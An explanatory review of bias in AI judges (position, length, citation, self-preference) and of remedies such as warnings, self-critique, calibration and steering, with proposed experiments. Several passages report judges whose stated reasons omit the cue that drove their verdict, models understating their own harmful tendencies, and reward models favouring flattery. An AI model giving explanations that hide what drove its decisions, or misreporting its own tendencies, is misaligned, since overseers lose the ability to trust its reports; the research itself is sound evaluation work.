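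A smaller test used 50 pairs of answers to questions about company finances. In each pair, the weaker answer skipped a step in the arithmetic. DeepSeek chose the better answer in at least 88% of comparisons under the first three sets of instructions, but in only 46% under "correctness first". Claude stayed at 94%. Rewording Claude's instructions made little difference, except when the new version required a tie whenever the final answers matched. Claude then declared a tie every time.

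TRACE, the paper's method, hides the cue instead of warning the judge about it. A first call to the model reduces each answer to a fixed record of its conclusion, supporting facts, reasoning, gaps and unsupported claims, leaving out the citations. A second call compares the records. With TRACE, each of the five judges chose the better answer at least 96.5% of the time on the pairs with a real difference. But the records list missing support, so the first call may already do much of the judging. TRACE also costs five to six times as much as a single verdict.

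Citations can also change a ranking. The researchers compared two versions of a question-answering system. Both gave complete answers, but only one displayed citations. GPT-5.5 preferred the version with citations in 371 of 400 comparisons. With "correctness first" instructions, it preferred that version in only 2 and rated the other 398 as ties. A warning is therefore useful when the systems differ only in presentation, but it can hide the better system when they also differ in how well they support their answers.

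### Asking the judge to consider the opposite

Psychologists have long tried to reduce bias by asking people why their first judgement might be wrong. *Could you be wrong* (2025) draws on this research, including a 1984 paper on "considering the opposite", for a prompt that asks language models to question themselves. It concerns language models in general, not judges. No published study appears to have measured an LLM judge's position or length bias after prompting it to argue for the opposite verdict.

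The closest test is in *GRP*, where Song, Zheng and Luo (2025) asked judges which of two answers was worse, rather than better, and took the other as the winner. They expected this to help because finding one clear flaw may be easier than weighing two sets of strengths, and because models trained to be agreeable may be too ready to endorse an answer.

Three judges evaluated the same 350 JudgeBench pairs, all written by GPT-4o, and a verdict counted as correct only if it was right in both orders. Accuracy rose from 62% to 66% for GPT-4o, from 57% to 59% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 60% to 66% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a simpler prompt, each gained between 4 and 5 points.

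Song and colleagues suggest that stronger judges benefit more, but the results on their second set of pairs, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, do not fit this pattern. On those pairs, Gemini gained 6.0 points, Claude 1.9 and GPT-4o only 0.7. They also could not tell whether the gains came from better judgement or greater consistency, since either would raise the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders.

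Reversing the question should not by itself remove a judge's preference for a position or label. A judge that tends to name "Assistant A" favours the first answer when asked which is better, and the second when asked which is worse. Combining the verdicts from both questions could cancel that tendency, but Song and colleagues used only one question at a time.

Two other prompts resemble the human technique. Yin and colleagues' self-critique prompt has the judge check whether a bias affected its verdict, but not whether the opposite verdict might be right. Hsiao's prompt made judges argue both sides before stating their confidence, but Hsiao did not measure bias between two answers.

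### Prompts and corrections on the same judge

A fair comparison applies a warning and a correction to the same judge and the same items. Barzdukas and colleagues did this for self-preference. The warning failed, and steering changed most of the unjustified self-votes along with many correct ones. Their test covered only one small model, one bias and one wording of the warning.

Other studies cover only one side of this comparison. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* compared several corrections on the same verdicts but did not include a warning to the judge. On PKU, its largest benchmark, the position error was 2.8% with CallM and 7.7% with CalibraEval, the next best method. The length error was 5.6% with CallM and 19.2% with averaging over both orders, the next best method.

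*Inside the Unfair Judge* varied the prompt by asking for step-by-step reasoning, strict marking, both or neither. Strict marking lowered the average score from about 8.5 to about 5.5 out of 10 but did not make the judge less biased, since irrelevant negative cues still lowered scores under all four prompts. None of the prompts named a bias, and the paper compared steering with rewriting the answer, not with warning the judge. *CogBias* (2026) compares a model's activations under prompts that encourage or discourage a mental shortcut, but it studies language models generally, not judges in particular. Lukassen and colleagues told every judge to ignore order and length, so their results include no unwarned judge for comparison.

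No published study appears to have used the same judge and items to compare a warning with either probability calibration or regression on finished verdicts. It is therefore unknown whether a warning about length would work better than the AlpacaEval correction, or a warning about position better than PriDe.

A developer could compare a warning with these corrections in a simple experiment. They would run the same pairs with and without the warning, apply each correction to both sets of verdicts, and compare all the results with human labels. This would also show whether the warning and the corrections work well together. The developer would need to estimate each correction again after adding the warning, because a new prompt can change the size or direction of the bias.

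### Results by study

The studies in the table below used different judges, test items and measures, so only rows from the same study are comparable. Changes are in percentage points unless the table gives another scale.

| Study | Bias | Remedy | Effect | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Authority | Warning | Accuracy up 12 to 24 | Three correct verdicts lost for Claude; no test with citations on the correct answer |
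| | Authority | Self-critique | Accuracy up 6 to 15 | Two extra calls |
| | Position | Warning | Consistency from −2 to +4 | Assumes a lean towards the first answer |
| | Position | Self-critique | Consistency from −2 to +4 | Two extra calls |
| | Position | External critic | Consistency down 4 to 23 | Also lowered accuracy in 5 of 9 cases on new biases |
| | Length | Warning | Accuracy from −1 to +1 | None clear |
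| | Length | Self-critique | Accuracy up 1 to 15 | Two extra calls |
| *Judging the Judges* | Formatting | Step-by-step reasoning | Bias score from 0.68 to 0.49 (Claude) and 0.76 to 0.60 (Gemini Pro) | Stronger preference for length in some judges |
| | Errors of all kinds, MT-Bench | Reasoning, rubric and swapping | Agreement up 11.5 (Claude) and 7.5 (Gemini Flash) | Agreement down 13 for Llama on LLMBar |
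| *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* | Citations | Mild warning | Wins for slightly worse answers with citations fall from 10–50.5% to 0% | Up to 3 points fewer correct choices on real differences |
| | Citations | "Correctness first" | The same | 1 to 57 points fewer correct choices on real differences |
| | Citations | Hiding them (TRACE) | Better answer chosen at least 96.5% of the time | Five to six times the cost |
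| Barzdukas and colleagues | Self-preference | Warning | No unjustified self-votes changed | Some correct votes probably changed |
| | Self-preference | Best steering vectors | 97% of unjustified self-votes changed | 47% to 93% of justified self-votes changed too |
| Song and colleagues | No single bias | Asking for the worse answer | Correct in both orders up 1 to 6 | Not measured |

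## Why do some biases yield to correction tools and others to instructions?

One possible explanation is that the two groups of biases have different origins. A preference for "A" or for the first answer would be a by-product of how developers build and train the model, so removing it would take a tool that acts directly on the model. Deference to a citation would be a human failing that the model has copied, so advice that would help a person should help the model too.

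All of a language model's biases come from its architecture and its training. It learned deference to authority from text that people wrote and feedback that people gave. Tools can also remove human-like biases. *Inside the Unfair Judge* reports that editing a judge's activations almost completely undid the effect of a note about majority opinion.

### Where the biases come from

Position bias has the clearest link to architecture. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why causal masking, which lets each token draw only on earlier ones, favours the start of a text. The third token draws on the first directly and also through the second, which already contains information from the first. Each layer repeats this process, so early tokens gain influence. Wu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified network without a residual stream, the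 first token's share of the influence approaches 100% as the number of layers grows.

Position encodings, which give the model the distance between tokens, usually have the opposite effect because they weaken attention to distant text. If attention falls by a factor of e^(−m) with each token of distance, the most influential token after t layers is about t/(e^m − 1) tokens back. With m = 0.1, that is 19 tokens after 2 layers and 95 after 10. The model therefore favours earlier text as layers are added and later text as the decay gets stronger.

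Wu and colleagues also trained small networks to find which of eight labelled items matched a query. The match was equally likely to be in any position, yet the networks favoured early items, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. Architecture can therefore produce an order effect even when the training data is balanced. Unbalanced data adds to this effect. When the match was always first or last in training, networks with position encodings did best at the two ends and worst in the middle.

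LLM judges do not all favour the same position, so architecture can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues found that larger models tend to favour the first answer and smaller ones the second. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested six judges that scored single texts against a list of options, and some favoured the first option and others the last.

Wang and colleagues also blocked attention between the two answers, which leaves the position encoding as the main source of order effects. On reasoning questions, Llama-3-8B was then right 66.7% of the time when the better answer came second and 43.7% when it came first, as expected if the encoding favours nearby text. Qwen1.5-7B showed the opposite pattern, at 44.1% when the better answer came second and 60.7% when it came first. The test is artificial because neither model was trained with attention blocked this way, but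 the difference between the models suggests that training affects the direction of the bias.

Fine-tuning may change position bias too. Two of the typed decision models in Lukassen and colleagues' tests were sensitive to order, although the ordinary model they were built on hardly was. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026), a study of models that sort search results, suggests that one cause of such effects is fine-tuning data in which the relevant passages appear more often in some positions than in others.

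Label bias also has more than one source. Reif and Schwartz compared models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning made accuracy more even across labels but often made the average label probabilities less even. The models became more confident on some labels and were still biased toward certain ones.

Length and formatting biases come at least partly from preference data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 answer pairs from the training data of four reward models. When only one answer used a list or similar structure, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. They then rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. Across five features, including length, the correlation between the feature and preference averaged +0.36 for a reward model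 and −0.12 for people, so the model had learned to reward features that people, on average, slightly disliked.

The skew in the data can be small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback greatly amplifies such a skew.

A bias that looks human can also be much stronger in the judge than in people. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, three commercial judges preferred the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

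Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) made the most direct attempt to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning on bias, in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They studied 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, three times with different random seeds. If biases came from the instruction data, models that shared that data should have similar biases, whereas if they came from pretraining, models with the same starting point should.

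The pretrained model mattered more than the instruction data. On a measure of how well models form groups, from −1 to 1, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028 and at random 0.014. Even the best score is low, so the groups were loose. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so "pretraining" here covers more than the text they were trained on. However, Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, which are much more alike.

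They did not test judges. But if human-like biases form mainly in pretraining, those biases are at least as deep-seated as label bias, yet a warning in the prompt can weaken one of them, deference to authority.

### Four other explanations

| Explanation | Remedy it concerns | The remedy should work when |
|---|---|---|
| Measurability | Correction tools | A developer can measure the bias without knowing which answer is better |
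| Uniformity | Correction tools | The bias shifts every logit by the same amount |
| Visibility | Instructions | The cause is in the text, where the judge can reason about it |
| Knowledge | Instructions | The model has read about the bias and can apply the lesson |

These explanations conflict only in part, because a bias can be both easy to measure and easy to reason about. Either correction tools or instructions should work on such a bias.

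### Measurability and uniformity

The results of correction tools fit well with the idea that a bias is easier to correct when it can be measured. Swapping the order of two answers reveals position bias without any labels, but a judge's verdicts alone can't show whether it favors long answers for their length or their quality. Corrections that use no labels have been safer for position bias than for length bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a case where two ways of removing the effect of length from a reward model also lowered its accuracy. Failures more than doubled on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

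If missing information is the obstacle, human labels should remove most of the difference in how well the two biases can be corrected. They did in the CallM experiments, where methods without labels corrected position bias clearly better than length bias, while CallM, which uses labels, corrected both about equally well.

By the same reasoning, tools should work on authority bias. A developer could add a fake citation to a copy of an answer and have the judge compare the two. If the judge chose the copy 86% of the time and the original 14%, the bias would be log(0.86/0.14), or about 1.8 logits. The developer could then subtract that amount whenever only one answer had citations. None of the citation studies discussed earlier tried this. The two kinds of bias may therefore seem to need different remedies partly because researchers have tested different remedies on each.

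Uniformity gets less support, because even position bias is not always constant. Zhang and colleagues counted the pairs of news summaries on which a judge picked the same position in both orders:

| Judge | Second position both times | First position both times |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 794 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 273 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68 | 38 |

Haiku's results look like a constant shift. DeepSeek's could mean that it leans one way on some pairs and the other way on others, or that chance decided many close calls. If the direction of its bias does vary between pairs, subtracting the average would remove little of the bias.

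Length is even less uniform, because GPT-4o-mini rewarded elaboration and penalised filler.

When a bias varies from case to case, only tools that subtract a fixed amount fail. Judging each pair of answers in both orders cancels the order effect even if its size differs between pairs, and Wang and colleagues' edit to attention removes order effects of any size. Training can also correct biases that depend on content. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on extra pairs in which the worse answer had an exaggerated feature, such as length or jargon. Disagreement with the human majority fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, which they attribute to overcorrection.

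### Visibility

A fake citation is part of the text the judge reads, but a raised probability for the token "A" is not. If warnings work only when the cause of a bias is visible in the text, they should help with fake citations and claims about majority opinion but not with labels or order. Yin and colleagues' results mostly fit this prediction. Their warnings helped a lot with authority bias and a little with majority claims, but had no consistent effect on position bias.

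Length is the main exception. The judge can detect that one answer is longer, yet a warning about length did not help even Gemma, which had plenty of room to improve.

The order of the answers is also visible, since the judge reads one before the other. A better explanation might be that a warning works when it gives the judge something to check. A judge warned about citations can disregard them and check whether the claim is true, but one told to ignore order has nothing in the text to examine. Length falls in between, because the judge must assess whether the extra sentences add anything. That would explain why a written self-critique helped with Gemma's length bias when a warning did not.

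Judges can also react to a visible cue without mentioning it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented labels to pairs of answers, such as the dates 1950 and 2025, then swapped the labels without changing the answers. The table shows how much the swap changed how often judges chose the first answer, always in favour of the newer date, and how often their stated reasons mentioned the date.

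| Judge | Material | Shift in verdicts | Reasons that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Creative writing | 71 points | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Factual explanations | 30 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Factual explanations | 37 points | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Creative writing | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual explanations | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Creative writing | 29 points | 5% |

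A recent date may be a fair reason to trust a factual explanation but a poor reason to prefer a story. The output format put the verdict before the reason, so the judge may have written its reasons to justify a decision it had already made. The reasons still show that a developer can't find this bias by reading a judge's explanations. Marioriyad and colleagues did not test whether a warning would have reduced the bias.

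### Knowledge of bias and knowledge of oneself

Yin and colleagues favour the explanation based on knowledge. They suggest that large models already know about cognitive biases but use this knowledge only when a prompt brings it up.

One of their experiments offers some support. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.8% on the authority test with the standard prompt. Asking it to check its verdict for "any systematic bias" raised this to 80.8%. Naming authority bias raised it to 84.4%, as did listing all seven biases without identifying the relevant one. Claude could find the relevant bias from the list, but the list included definitions, so it may have relied on those rather than on what it remembered from training.

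Position bias is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Psychologists have written about order effects in people for decades, and papers on LLM judges have discussed position and length bias since 2023. A model released in 2026 was very likely trained on text about both biases, yet warnings about them did little to reduce them.

When the direction of a bias differs between judges, general information about the bias may not be enough for a judge to correct itself. The judge would also need information about the direction of its own bias.

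In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this kind of self-knowledge in 12 models. They asked each model how often it would, for example, abandon a correct answer when a user objected, then measured how often it did. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was only +0.04. It rose to +0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave +0.28. The answers reflected a general idea of how AI systems behave. Models also reported 15 percentage points less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. The largest models were no better at recognising which tendencies were their own.

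In other experiments, models have shown more insight into their own choices. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options by weighing five attributes. The weights were random, so the models could not guess them from common sense, and the training examples showed only choices. When the models were asked how much each attribute mattered to them, their answers correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Without the fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. Training the models to report accurately also improved their reports about preferences that the fine-tuning had not given them.

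*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the fine-tuning could have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which the model later recalled without observing its own decisions. A result in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) is harder to explain this way. Researchers used only a steering vector to make a model prefer risky options, and the model could still report that it was risk-seeking.

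A weight on an attribute resembles the length coefficient c in the verdict formula, so a judge might learn to report its own preference for long answers. None of these four works asked a judge to estimate its position or length bias. Position bias would be easier to test, because a developer can measure the actual bias by swapping the answers and compare it with the judge's report.

### How self-critique could reduce position bias

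Self-critique made Claude and Gemma more consistent across the two orders, a result that the visibility explanation does not predict. If knowledge of the bias were responsible, naming position bias should have helped Claude more than the general request did, but it did not.

Self-critique may make the judge better at telling the answers apart. The position term would stay the same but change fewer verdicts, just as it changes fewer verdicts when the answers differ more in quality.

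This would also explain why training on misleading pairs made Park and colleagues' judge more consistent, even though those pairs did not target order. If the explanation is right, any extra reasoning that improves accuracy will also reduce the effect of order, even if the prompt doesn't mention bias. Subtracting the position term would still help, because the extra reasoning doesn't remove it.

### An experiment that could decide between them

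Existing studies can't distinguish between these explanations because they rarely apply both correction tools and instructions to the same biases. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* tested nine strategies, all of them prompts or ways of combining verdicts, and none reduced length bias in every judge. Yin and colleagues covered seven biases but did not correct probabilities, fit a regression or edit the judge.

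A better experiment would apply every remedy to every bias in the same judges. The judges would need open weights, since some remedies change the model. The biases should differ in the properties that the explanations rely on:

| Bias | Measurable without labels | Gives the judge something to check | Widely discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Yes | No | Yes |
| Length | Only with paired versions | Yes, with effort | Yes |
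| Fake citations | Only with paired versions | Yes | Yes |
| A planted preference for an arbitrary word | Yes | Yes | No |

To create the planted preference, researchers could fine-tune a copy of each judge to favour answers that contain a particular word, such as "river". They would know the size of the bias because they had set it, much as *Self-Interpretability* set its models' weights. The model would have read nothing about a bias towards this word. If such knowledge matters, a general warning about bias should help with citations but not with "river". If it is enough for the cue to be visible, a warning that names the cue should work equally well for both.

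The remedies would include a general warning, a specific one, self-critique, a post-hoc correction, an edit to the activations and fine-tuning. Another condition should include an instruction to think again but no mention of bias, to separate the effect of the warning from that of extra reasoning. The cue should appear in the better answer half the time, so that a judge can't succeed by rejecting every answer that has it.

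The samples would also have to be larger than Yin and colleagues' 500 items per bias. If a remedy changes whether the judge is right on 10% of pairs, an experiment needs about 2,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a net accuracy gain of 2 percentage points. Several published effects of warnings on position and length bias are about that size.
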